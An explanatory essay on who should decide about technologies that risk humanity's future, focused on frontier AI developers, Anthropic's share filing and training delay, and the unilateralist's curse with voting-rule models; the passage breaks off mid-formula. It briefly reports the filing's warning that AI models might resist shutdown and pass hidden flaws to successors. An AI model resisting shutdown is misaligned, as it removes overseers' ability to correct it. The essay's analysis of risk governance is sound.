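# Who should decide on technologies that put all of humanity at risk, and what caution requires of them

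## The question and why it arises

Some technologies let a few people take a step that could affect everyone alive. Nuclear weapons are the best-known example, and certain experiments in biology and physics have raised the same issue. The most prominent case at the end of 2026 is artificial intelligence (AI). A few companies decide how fast to build more capable systems, and some of their leaders say publicly that the outcome could be disastrous. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2025 that he saw a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Elon Musk of xAI warned in 2023 of "civilization destruction".

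Both men lead *frontier AI developers*, the companies that train the most capable AI models. In the United States these are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, whose heads all signed a voluntary accord on AI with President Donald Trump in September 2026. The companies compete closely, and OpenAI and Google each released new models in November, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, *AI #196*). Amodei estimates that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

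Anthropic's position in December 2026 shows how these decisions are made. The company listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Eleven days later its CEO, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that halting AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for a slower pace. He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the most expensive stage of building one, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its makers intend). Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident forced the delay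 and that Anthropic would extend it if needed. Anthropic thus set the standard, chose the length of the delay and will judge for itself when to end it.

On the same day, the heads of OpenAI published their own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. They said it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, and also proposed limits on how capable superintelligence (AI that exceeds human-level intelligence) should become relative to people.

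A *unilateral act* is a step that affects everyone and that one actor can take whatever the others think of it. Training and using a much more capable model is a unilateral act if the model could cause worldwide harm. Holding a model back is different because the company decides only its own conduct, and its rivals remain free to go ahead. Amodei, however, also applies the word "unilaterally" to Anthropic's voluntary commitments.

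### How such a decision differs from ordinary business risk

A company that sells shares in the United States must list its risks for investors. Anthropic's filing devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The risks range from the loss of key staff to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". David Hsu, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, said of the latter in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that "this is not an ordinary technology risk". Because the filing is written for shareholders, it describes a serious safety incident as something that could damage Anthropic's reputation, bring stricter regulation and so hurt its business. It is not meant to assess the harm to people who own no shares.

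Those people have no part in the decision. An investor who dislikes the risks can decline to buy, and a customer can cancel a subscription. Someone who has never used an AI system has no comparable way out of a disaster that AI causes. In the South African Daily Maverick, the columnist Steven Boykey Sidley quoted the technology critic Tristan Harris as saying that "basically six people" determine the future for eight billion without their consent.

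The harm may also be irreversible. A carmaker that discovers a faulty brake can recall the cars and learn from the accidents, but nobody would be left to learn from human extinction. Lesser harms could be hard to undo too. Anthropic told investors that its models might "resist shutdown", and that models helping to build their successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate".

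There is also no record of past cases from which to estimate the risk, and nobody would be left to record a human extinction. A motor insurer sets its prices from millions of accidents, but nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so estimates of the risk rest on argument and judgement and differ widely. Years without a disaster are weak evidence that the risk is low. Ten years would pass without a catastrophe about 90% of the time if the chance were 1% a year, and still about 60% of the time if it were 5% a year.

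Amodei raised another problem with such numbers in a television interview in September 2026. He said that a fixed percentage makes the danger sound like "a roll of the dice", when the size of the risk depends on what companies and governments do, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. This is a reason to specify the course of action behind each estimate, including his own earlier figure of one in four.

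Finally, no insurer or court could compensate people for the loss. Insurance works because many people pay premiums and only a few suffer a loss at any one time, but a worldwide catastrophe would strike the policyholders and the insurer together. Anthropic reportedly concedes in its filing that insurers may lack the experience and capacity to cover losses on this scale, though the fullest account of that passage comes from a weak source, Pravda.Ru's *Anthropic S-1 Warns of AI Existential Risks and Shutdown Resistance*. Anthropic also acknowledges that people harmed by its models could sue it, but any damages would have to come out of the company's assets. If a court seized all of Anthropic at a value of $1 trillion, roughly what the market expected before the listing, and divided it among eight billion people, each would receive about $125. The prospect of paying damages normally gives a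 company a reason to weigh the harm it may do, but that reason weakens once the possible harm far exceeds everything the company owns.

### Expected value, global catastrophe and existential catastrophe

The usual tool for comparing risky options is *expected value*, the sum of the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new technology will save 10 million lives if all goes well, but has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that kills 1 billion people instead. The expected value in lives is 0.99 × 10 million minus 0.01 × 1 billion, a loss of 100,000. Someone who estimates the chance of disaster at 0.5% gets a gain of 4.95 million. The table gives the result for three estimates of the risk and two sizes of disaster.

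| Estimated chance of disaster | Expected lives if disaster would kill one billion | Expected lives if disaster would kill all eight billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.1 million | −70.1 million |
| 0.5% | +4.95 million | −30.05 million |
| 0.1% | +8.99 million | +1.99 million |

The break-even probability is about 1 in 100 for the smaller disaster and about 1 in 800 for the larger one. Two people who agree about the benefits and the harms can therefore reach opposite conclusions because one thinks the disaster slightly more likely.

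The same method can be used to evaluate a delay. If waiting a year cut the chance of the smaller disaster from 1% to 0.5%, but reduced the number of lives saved from 10 million to 8 million, the expected value would rise from a loss of 100,000 lives to a gain of 2.96 million. With other figures, the delay would lower the expected value. This calculation can include Amodei's point about choices, since each option has its own probability.

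The table's two columns correspond to two kinds of risk. A *global catastrophic risk* is a chance of harm on a world scale, such as a pandemic that kills a billion people. An *existential risk* is a chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Every existential risk is also a global catastrophic risk, but the pandemic would not be an existential catastrophe, because humanity could recover from it. An existential catastrophe need not kill everyone. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might also qualify. For those who count the lives of future generations, extinction would be a far greater loss than the eight billion lives in the example.

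Public statements about AI do not always make clear which risk the speaker means. Amodei's "really, really badly" could refer to either. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, was more specific, estimating a greater than 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years.

### Who can act, who gains and who bears the risk

In simple cases, the person who decides to take a risk also gets the benefit and bears the harm. A climber who attempts a dangerous ridge makes the choice, enjoys the summit and may fall. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compared the pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette. The comparison is inexact, because a player of Russian roulette knows the odds and risks his own life, whereas people pursuing superintelligence don't know the odds and put everyone else at risk too.

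For frontier AI, very few people are able to act. Mowshowitz concluded from the share filing that Anthropic's founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share, and that together with the employees they can overrule the trust in its governance structure (thezvi, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Governments can act in another sense, by forbidding or requiring things of the companies in their territory. A thief who copied a model's weights would also be able to act, which is one reason the security of the weights matters.

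The group that gains is larger. Shareholders, employees and suppliers such as the chipmaker Nvidia profit directly. States hope for a military or economic advantage. Amodei also points to advances in medicine and science and a reduction in poverty, which could benefit people who have never heard of Anthropic.

The risk falls on everyone, including the developers and their families, unlike pollution from a factory whose owner lives upwind of it. The developers' fear of the outcome may therefore well be sincere, but they also help make the decision and have a large private stake in going ahead, which the rest of humanity does not. Future generations might gain or lose more than anyone, but they can take no part in the decision.

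### Three questions that are easily confused

Much of the public argument mixes three separate questions. Are a few actors likely to judge wrongly? Are they entitled to decide, even if they judge well? Which rule or institution would do better?

Whether a few actors are likely to misjudge the risk is a question of fact that depends on how good their information is, how their incentives affect their estimates, and what happens when several of them decide separately. The researcher Jacob Coxon addressed this question when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI "is acting responsibly", as NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* (2026) reported. Amodei also addressed it when he wrote that developers can make the risks very small with the right choices.

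Who is entitled to decide is a moral and political question that better forecasting would not settle. A surgeon may be right that an operation is in the patient's interest and still need her consent, and she may be entitled to refuse even if refusing is a mistake. In an opinion column in the *Indian Express*, Sharma and Monalisa asked why the decision over speed still rests "largely inside companies competing for capital and strategic advantage". Their question involves both judgement and entitlement, since competition might distort the companies' judgement, and even a company with sound judgement might lack the authority to decide for others.

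Choosing a rule or institution requires comparing the alternatives. Evidence that developers judge badly does not show that a legislature, a regulator or a popular vote would judge better, and a body with a strong claim to authority may be slow or poorly informed. In his column, for example, Sidley argued that the public has a legitimate claim on how systems that shape billions of lives are governed and proposed a vote, but admitted that he had no idea what to ask on the ballot paper. Conversely, someone who trusts today's developers might still want a binding rule, because future developers may be less careful.

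A person can also combine the answers in unexpected ways. Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, which is a view about judgement and skill, but he is uneasy that a few private companies control a technology that, in his words, "belongs to all of us". He also calls for federal legislation but rejects a halt. It is therefore hard to infer someone's answers to the three questions from whether they want to "slow down".

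### Caution norms

Most proposals for improving on the developers' discretion call for a *caution norm*, which is any shared expectation, informal or legal, that restrains dangerous work. Anthropic's six-week delay is not a caution norm because it is one company's choice. The same is true of its plan to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on more capable successors. Either would become a norm if developers came to expect it of one another, or if a law required it of them all.

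Three forms of restraint recur across fields. A *moratorium* is an agreed halt to a kind of work, for a set time or until stated conditions are met. The advocacy group Irreplaceable is campaigning for one on all frontier AI development. A *licence* is permission that an authority must grant before the work may begin, and that it can withdraw. An *outside review* is done by people who do not answer to those doing the work, and it restrains them only as far as somebody can act on the findings.

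## Why the most optimistic actor ends up deciding

A group of careful people who all want what is best for everyone can still take harmful steps too often if each of them can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg called this the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their invented examples, each of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth judges that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, so the whole world cools by almost one degree even though the other nineteen refused.

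### The model

The argument can be put as a simple mathematical model in which any of N actors can take the same step. The step has a true value V for the world, which is positive if it does more good than harm and negative if it does more harm than good. Nobody knows V, so each actor estimates it and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Each estimate equals V plus a random error, which is as likely to be positive as negative and is independent of the other actors' errors. One actor going ahead is enough for the step to happen.

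Suppose that the step is harmful, so that V is negative. An actor rightly holds back if its error is too small to lift the estimate above zero, which means an error smaller than −V. Let F(x) stand for the probability that an error is smaller than x. Each actor then holds back with probability F(−V). Because the errors are independent, all N actors hold back with probability F(−V) multiplied by itself N times. The probability P that at least one of them goes ahead is what remains:

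P = 1 − F(−V)^N

F(−V) is less than 1, so its Nth power shrinks as N grows, and P climbs towards certainty.

The table uses the formula to give the chance that somebody takes a harmful step, for three values of V. The errors are assumed to follow a bell curve (the normal distribution) with a standard deviation of 1, so a step with V = −1 is harmful by the size of a typical error.

| Number of actors | V = −0.5 | V = −1 | V = −2 |
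|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 52.2% | 29.2% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 77.1% | 49.9% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 57.8% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 82.2% | 20.6% |

The published article and the earlier working paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), *The Unilateralist's Curse*, both put the chance for V = −1 above 50% "for just four agents". The formula gives 49.9% for four, so the chance passes 50% only with the fifth actor. The error does not affect the argument.

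There are also five leading American frontier developers. If the model fitted them, a step that each company had an 84% chance of rightly rejecting would still go ahead more often than not. The curse does much less damage when the step is plainly bad, as the last column (V = −2) shows, but "plainly bad" here is relative to the size of the errors. In the earlier example of a technology that might kill everyone, lowering the estimated risk from 1% to 0.1% turned a large expected loss into a gain. When estimates differ that much, a step with a large expected loss can still look beneficial to somebody.

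Letting people act alone works well for beneficial steps. If V = +1, a single actor would wrongly hold back 15.9% of the time, but all five would do so only about once in 10,000 cases. The problem arises with steps that may be harmful on balance, and it is most serious when nobody can reverse them, so the model does not imply that people should need permission for everything. Bostrom and colleagues point out that reversible steps still carry a milder form of the problem, since people waste effort on undoing them and may notice the harm too late.

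### Auctions, juries and vetoes

Economists already knew of a similar effect in auctions, called the *winner's curse*. When several firms bid for the right to drill an oilfield, each estimates how much oil is there, and the firm with the highest estimate bids the most and wins. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest one is probably too high, so the winner tends to overpay. Extra bidders make this worse. With errors like those in the table, the highest of two estimates exceeds the truth by 0.56 on average, the highest of five by 1.16 and the highest of ten by 1.54. For a step with V = −1, the most optimistic of five actors will therefore, on average, estimate a value slightly above zero.

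A bidder in an auction wants a profit, and if it overpays it loses its own money, which gives it a reason to be more careful next time. The actors in the model want the common good, and a mistake by any one of them harms everyone.

Under a different decision rule, majority voting, adding people to a group can improve its decisions. The French philosopher Condorcet proved this in 1785 with his *jury theorem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that the theorem applies to yes-or-no questions and assumes that members are competent (more likely to be right than wrong) and judge independently. Under these conditions, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer, and its chance of doing so approaches certainty as the group grows. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among three people is right about 65% of the time, and one among 101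 people about 98%.

Bostrom and colleagues describe their result as the reverse of Condorcet's. They present his theorem as a claim about a group's average estimate, which is looser than the original, but the contrast holds whether the group votes or averages. Suppose five actors consider a step with V = −1. If they vote, they approve it 3.1% of the time. If they average their estimates, they approve it 1.3% of the time. If each can act alone, the step goes ahead 57.8% of the time. The actors have the same information in all three cases.

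A group can also err by being too cautious. In a *spoiler case*, a step needs everyone's cooperation, so the most pessimistic actor decides. With the signs reversed, the same arithmetic gives a 57.8% chance that at least one of five actors with a veto would block a step worth +1. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. They add that some vetoes presumably reflect national interests, while others may reflect honest disagreement about the common good.

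### Rabbits and the hydrogen bomb

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England. According to Bostrom and colleagues, many others could have done the same. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they multiplied enormously and destroyed large areas of farmland. One man's optimism was enough to cause this, and nobody could reverse it. But Austin also mentioned his own pleasure in the hunting and the "touch of home", so his motives do not quite match those in the model. It is also unclear from the story whether any other landowner had considered importing rabbits and decided it was too dangerous.

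The second case fits the motives better. Until the late 1970s, it seems only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that secrecy allowed a small security elite to set nuclear policy without public scrutiny, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it. They accepted that this might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa build the bomb, but judged that the benefit of openness was greater.

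This episode also shows how hard it can be to count the actors. Anyone who relied on the four governments to keep quiet would have missed a magazine that could work out the secret for itself. But the governments' restraint is weak evidence that publication was harmful, because they had their own military reasons for secrecy. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publication was a mistake. The model does not settle the question, because it predicts how often groups go wrong, not whether a particular act was wrong.

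### What happens when the assumptions fail

No real group matches the model exactly. The table below changes one assumption at a time, for a step with V = −1.

| Change to the model | One actor goes ahead | At least one of five goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 15.9% | 57.8% |
| Half the variance of the errors is common to all | 15.9% | 41.4% |
| All actors make the same error | 15.9% | 15.9% |
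| Errors are twice as large | 30.9% | 84.2% |
| Everyone is too optimistic by 0.5 | 30.9% | 84.2% |
| Everyone is too pessimistic by 0.5 | 6.7% | 29.2% |
| Each actor gains privately, as if the step were worth 1 more | 50.0% | 96.9% |
| Actors' values differ as widely as their estimates | 24.0% | 74.6% |

Shared errors weaken the curse. If all the actors rely on the same mistaken study, they reach the same estimate, and ten of them are no more dangerous than one. But then none of them can catch the mistake, and a vote would not help, because everyone would vote the same way. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, see a "fundamental tension" between voters' independence and their competence, the two premises of most jury theorems. People often become competent by learning from common sources, and they pick up the errors in those sources too. Companies that read the same research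 and hire one another's staff are probably neither fully independent nor in full agreement, so the number of actors still matters, but less than the formula implies.

The curse is stronger when actors make larger errors in judgment, and larger errors are likely for the worst risks. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, pointed out that there is little data on very unlikely disasters, so each actor's conclusion depends heavily on its theoretical model, and different actors reach very different views.

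The unilateralist's curse arises even when no one is biased. Shared optimism makes a harmful step more likely and shared pessimism makes it less likely, but a little extra caution does not remove the curse. In the table, a group that is too pessimistic by half a standard deviation still goes ahead almost twice as often as one unbiased actor.

Self-interest matters more than optimism. An actor that expects private gains from a step may take it even while believing that it is bad for the world. The mathematics is the same as for optimism, but better information would not solve the problem, because the actor has made no error. The prospect of legal liability or public blame has the opposite effect. Frontier developers have both kinds of motive, and the private gains are very large.

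Competition also undermines the assumption that it makes no difference who acts. A company may believe that a rival will soon take the same step less safely, and so take it first even though it would rather nobody did. If several companies each think they are the safest, they all have this reason to move first.

A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay critical of the idea, argued that the result no longer holds if the actors are not all pursuing the common good, for instance because of "fundamental value differences". This is correct but incomplete. If the actors want different things, no single V exists, and nobody can say that the step happens too often without choosing a standard. But the selection effect remains, because the actor whose values most favour the step will still be the one to take it, whatever the rest of the group wants. If harm is judged by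 the group's average values, the chance that at least one of five actors goes ahead with a harmful step rises to 74.6%.

The model also assumes that each actor decides once, but in practice people reconsider. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and he decided to tell nobody. After war broke out, he feared that Germany was building a bomb and told his colleagues about the idea. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with triggering Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. If each of five actors considered a step with V = −1 on three occasions, with an independent error each time, the chance that at least one would go ahead would rise from 57.8% to 92.5%. The errors would rarely be entirely independent, but any reconsideration gives an actor another chance to judge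 the step too optimistically.

The model also treats a go-ahead as final. Armstrong gave the example of a researcher who finds a molecule that might treat malaria but might have side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because many later stages of drug development are designed to find dangers. Other institutions, such as international negotiations, also force actors to share information and compare estimates. In Armstrong's view, the curse therefore matters most for extreme risks, badly regulated areas and new technologies. He cited lead in petrol, which governments in the 1920s were not equipped to catch, and wrote that future AI would fall into all three categories.

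### Actors who see the problem coming

An actor who understands the curse has a reason to distrust its own favourable estimate. Its decision changes the outcome only if everyone else holds back, because otherwise the step happens anyway. It should therefore ask what the step is probably worth *given that all the others have judged it harmful*. In symbols, with "win" meaning that the actor's decision is the one that counts:

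P(V | win) = P(win | V) × P(V) / P(win)

P(V) is the actor's belief before anyone made an estimate, and P(V | win) is that belief after allowing for the others' reluctance. Experienced bidders make a similar adjustment in auctions when they bid less than they estimate the item is worth.

Bostrom and colleagues turned this into a rule that each actor should go ahead only if its estimate exceeds a threshold T, which is the same for everyone. They assumed that V follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, so good and bad steps are equally common, and that the actors' errors have the same spread. The best threshold is then zero for one actor, 0.54 for two and 1 for four, and a recalculation confirms the last two figures. If four actors use the threshold of 1, a step with V = −1 goes ahead only 8.8% of the time, compared with 49.9% if they act on any positive estimate. A step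 with V = +1 still goes ahead 93.8% of the time, compared with 99.9%.

The rule is hard to follow because the actors must know how many of them there are, how large their errors tend to be and how common harmful steps are, and each must trust the others to use the same threshold. If most of the available steps were harmful, the right threshold would be higher. Bostrom and colleagues present the threshold as one way of following a more general *principle of conformity*, under which actors become less willing to act alone, by enough to offset the curse. They doubt that people can usually manage such calculations, so they also suggest simpler ways of following the principle, in which actors keep their own opinion but defer to the group when deciding whether to act.

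Rational actors might also work the problem out separately, without agreeing on a rule. The theory comes from research on juries. When a jury must be unanimous to convict, a juror's vote affects the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent may reason that in that case the others must have seen strong evidence of guilt, and so vote to convict. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed in *Convicting the Innocent* that unanimity can therefore produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and that a larger jury may convict an innocent person more often.

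Suppose that any one of 15 actors can take a step alone. The step is equally likely to be good or bad, and taking a bad step would be as harmful as missing a good one. Each actor privately receives a favourable or unfavourable signal that is correct 75% of the time. If they all follow their signals, a bad step goes ahead unless all 15 signals are unfavourable, so it goes ahead 98.7% of the time.

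Suppose one actor has a favourable signal and knows that the others follow theirs. Its decision matters only if the other 14 have all held back, which would mean 14 unfavourable signals against its one favourable signal. The odds against the step being good would then be about 1.6 million to one, so the actor should hold back too. But if every actor reasons this way, nobody acts whatever their signal, so the others' inaction is no evidence about the step. The actor should then follow its own signal and go ahead.

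The way out of this circle is an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies that no actor can improve on by changing its own strategy alone. In the symmetric equilibrium, actors with unfavourable signals always hold back, and those with favourable signals act at random with a fixed probability a. That probability must be just high enough for the silence of the other 14 to cancel the actor's own favourable signal, so that good and bad look equally likely. With signals that are correct with probability p, this requires:

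a = (k − 1) / (kp − (1 − p)), where k = (p / (1 − p))^(1/(N − 1))

For N = 15 and p = 0.75, k is 1.082 and a is 14.5%, so an actor who thinks the step is good takes it only about one time in seven. The table compares the errors under different arrangements.

| Who decides, with signals 75% accurate | Bad step taken | Good step missed |
|---|---|---|
| One actor who follows its signal | 25.0% | 25.0% |
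| 15 actors who each follow their signal | 98.7% | almost never |
| 15 actors in equilibrium | 42.6% | 17.7% |
| A very large number of actors in equilibrium | 42.3% | 19.2% |
| Majority vote of 15 actors | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Rational actors thus avoid the worst of the curse, because adding more of them does not make a bad step certain. Still, 15 rational actors in equilibrium are wrong about 30% of the time on average, more often than a single actor deciding alone. A majority vote by the same 15 is wrong less than 2% of the time, because it uses all their signals.

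The equilibrium is also sensitive to its assumptions. With signals that are 95% accurate, a very large group takes a bad step about 15% of the time and misses a good one about 4% of the time. In another case, the signals are 75% accurate and a bad step would do more than twice as much harm as a good one would do good, so the actors require a 70% chance that the step is good. The group then takes a bad step only 12% of the time but misses a good one 69% of the time.

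These results assume that the actors cannot talk. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997), a reply to early work on strategic jurors, found that honest voting can be an equilibrium if jurors can communicate or if a split jury leads to a new trial, and that unanimity then performs better than any other rule. Actors who can each act unilaterally would also do much better if they pooled what they know. Rivals protecting commercial or military secrets are closer to the actors in the table, who cannot talk.

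### Experiments

Laboratory studies have tested both the reasoning about juries and the curse. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules (2000)*, groups of three or six people made jury-like decisions under majority or unanimity rules. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence. This roughly matched Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory, so ordinary people can take into account when their vote matters. The groups' decisions matched the theory less well.

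Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, tested the unilateralist's curse in eight experiments with 1,518 participants. Some experiments were scenario studies with elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, and others were games with members of the public. In every experiment, everyone who could impose an event had the same goal but different information.

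In *Unilateralist*, Baldava built a computer simulation of one of the games. One of two boxes holds a reward. The group opens box B if any member chooses it, and box A otherwise. Each member receives a private hint about which box holds the reward, with a stated reliability between 51% and 100%, and decides how reliable a hint pointing to B must be before choosing B. Solving the game for rational players gives a threshold that rises with the size of the group, at about 74% for three players, 89% for ten and 97% for fifty.

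Participants adjusted far too little for group size. In Baldava's approximation of the data, their average threshold was about 76% in groups of three and about 77% in groups of fifty. It was about four points higher when the reward was a dollar instead of a cent. If these second-hand figures are right, people in very small groups were about as cautious as they should have been, while people in large groups were much too ready to act.

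Lewis and colleagues found two habits behind such behaviour. When their own information made an event look only slightly better than the alternative, people often imposed it, even though others might know more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, so they sometimes held back from an event that looked desirable. The first habit was usually stronger, and people imposed events too often. The dislike of responsibility reduced this excess when only a few people could impose an event and they knew that the stakes were high. Both conditions hold for the leaders of the frontier developers. But these leaders share responsibility with colleagues and shareholders and can gain a great deal by going ahead, whereas everyone in the experiments had the same goal.

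## Deferring to a group: conformity, voting rules and who gets a vote

People who can act alone do so too often, even when they all want the same result. Bostrom and colleagues proposed the principle of conformity to correct this. It applies to anyone who can take or block a step alone and who wants what is best for everyone. Such a person should become less likely to act alone, by just enough that if everyone in that position did the same, the group would on average take the right number of steps. An actor can follow the principle without agreeing with the majority, and Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways of doing so.

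### Sharing, correcting and deferring

The actors can share their information and reasoning before anyone decides. This works very well in the model, as the earlier result for averaged estimates showed. In practice, they may not know who the others are, and sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, scientists accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air and must decide whether to publish. They cannot ask the wider scientific community without revealing the discovery.

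People may also still disagree after discussion. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that perfectly rational people cannot keep disagreeing about a probability if they started from the same beliefs and each knows the other's current estimate. Real people start from different beliefs, and many disputes about risk continue after everyone has read the same evidence.

An actor can also correct its own estimate, as with the thresholds and equilibrium strategies in the previous section. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites evidence that some people do this, including a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues, which found that firms bidding in US federal auctions allowed for the winner's curse well. But those firms bid with their own money and could learn from earlier auctions. Someone deciding whether to take a unique and irreversible step has had no such practice. The players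 in the experiments on the curse also hardly adjusted for the size of their group.

The remaining way is to defer to the group when acting while keeping one's own opinion ("comply in action, defy in thought"). Bostrom and colleagues illustrate it with a deliberately odd rule, under which the tallest person able to take the step takes it if they think it is good, and everyone else does nothing.

Letting the tallest person decide works because height has nothing to do with optimism. Unlike the most optimistic person, the tallest is as likely to underestimate the value of the step as to overestimate it. A step with V = −1 then goes ahead 15.9% of the time, however many people could take it, compared with 57.8% when any one of five people can act alone. The rule gives no protection if the tallest person is biased or foolish, and hardly anyone would accept it.

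The example still helps explain why a regulator can improve matters even if its staff judge no better than the people they regulate, because its authority does not depend on how favorably it views a particular step. That advantage shrinks if the industry chooses the regulator.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest more realistic rules and expect a mixture of them to work best. One is to follow existing laws and customs. After two studies in 2001 and 2002 that some people thought might help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information and to seek outside advice on them. The agreement had no legal force, but it made one enthusiastic editor less likely to decide alone. This approach is weaker between countries, because international law often has no rule on the matter. If everyone just obeys national law, the country that views a step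 most favourably will be the most likely to allow it.

Where no suitable institution exists, the actors can hold a majority vote and abide by the result. If they cannot communicate, each can try to predict the result and act only if it expects a majority in favour. People tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, so their predictions will often be wrong. The rule still helps if the most enthusiastic actors realise that they are unusually enthusiastic.

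Even an actor who is confident in its own judgement has reason to defer, because a group whose members all defer does better than one whose members all trust themselves, though deferring will sometimes mean forgoing a good step. In their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority. Raz held that one person normally has authority over others if following that person's directives would lead them to act better, by the reasons that already apply to them, than judging each case themselves.

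### How many should have to agree

A voting rule has to specify how many yes votes are enough to approve a step. Suppose five actors vote, and each votes yes if its own estimate of the step's value is above zero. The table uses the same errors as before. Its last column gives the average value per proposal if half of the proposed steps are worth +1 and half are worth −1.

| Yes votes needed out of five | Harmful step (V = −1) goes ahead | Good step (V = +1) wrongly blocked | Average value per proposal |
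|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8% | 0.01% | +0.21 |
| 2 | 18.1% | 0.28% | +0.41 |
| 3 | 3.1% | 3.1% | +0.47 |
| 4 | 0.28% | 18.1% | +0.41 |
| 5 | 0.01% | 57.8% | +0.21 |

Each additional vote required makes harmful steps rarer but also blocks more good ones. A simple majority has the best average score, close to the +0.5 that perfect judgement would achieve. Letting the tallest member decide scores +0.34.

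A simple majority is best here because the harm from a bad step equals the benefit from a good one. If each actor still judges correctly 84% of the time but the harm is more than about 5.3 times the benefit, requiring four votes is better than requiring three. Unanimity is best only when the harm is more than about 149 times the benefit. A step that risks human extinction for a modest gain could meet that condition, but few ordinary policies would.

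If a decision must be unanimous, everyone has a veto and the most pessimistic actor decides. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this spoiler case with a Norse myth. Hel, the goddess of the underworld, promised to release the god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him. Everything did except one giantess, so Baldr had to stay. A treaty that every signatory must ratify can fail in the same way.

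Vetoes are more likely to block a good step when more actors hold them. Suppose all 193 member states of the United Nations could block a step worth +2. Each would wrongly oppose it only 2.3% of the time, but if they judged independently, at least one would do so about 99% of the time. A veto-holder can therefore apply the principle of conformity too, since being the only one to object gives it some reason to suspect that it is too pessimistic.

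The motive behind a veto is not always clear. In 2011 the United States vetoed a draft Security Council resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that the resolution would hinder peace talks. Some governments might have seen the veto as an honest judgement about the common good, and others as loyalty to an ally.

The table leaves out one argument for vetoes, which is that supporters of a blocked step can usually propose it again, whereas nobody can undo an irreversible one. But repeated proposals are also dangerous. If supporters could put a step with V = −1 to a majority vote ten times, and the voters made fresh, independent errors each time, the chance that it would pass at least once would rise from 3.1% to 27%. A rule for irreversible steps should therefore also limit how often the same proposal can return without new evidence.

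### Solar geoengineering and the free driver

Solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, is a real case in which countries might need such a rule. The most likely method is to spread fine particles in the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere above the weather. Volcanoes do this naturally. After Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991, the average surface temperature fell by about 0.5°C over the next year or two.

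Climate policy usually suffers from free riders. Cutting emissions is expensive and benefits everyone, so each country is tempted to leave the work to others. The economist Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, described the opposite problem. Geoengineering might cost only about $8 billion a year, so one country with a medium-sized economy could in principle pay for it. He called such a country a *free driver*, because it could cheaply impose its preferred temperature on everyone else.

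Unlike the actors in the unilateralist's curse, Weitzman's countries make no mistakes about how much cooling would suit them. They disagree because their circumstances differ. But the country that wants the most cooling still decides, and every other country gets more than it wants.

Weitzman looked for a voting rule that would produce the best level of cooling for the world as a whole. Suppose that people in country i prefer the level xᵢ and that the actual level is y. Each person's loss is:

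- λ(y − xᵢ) if there is too much cooling
- (1 − λ)(xᵢ − y) if there is too little

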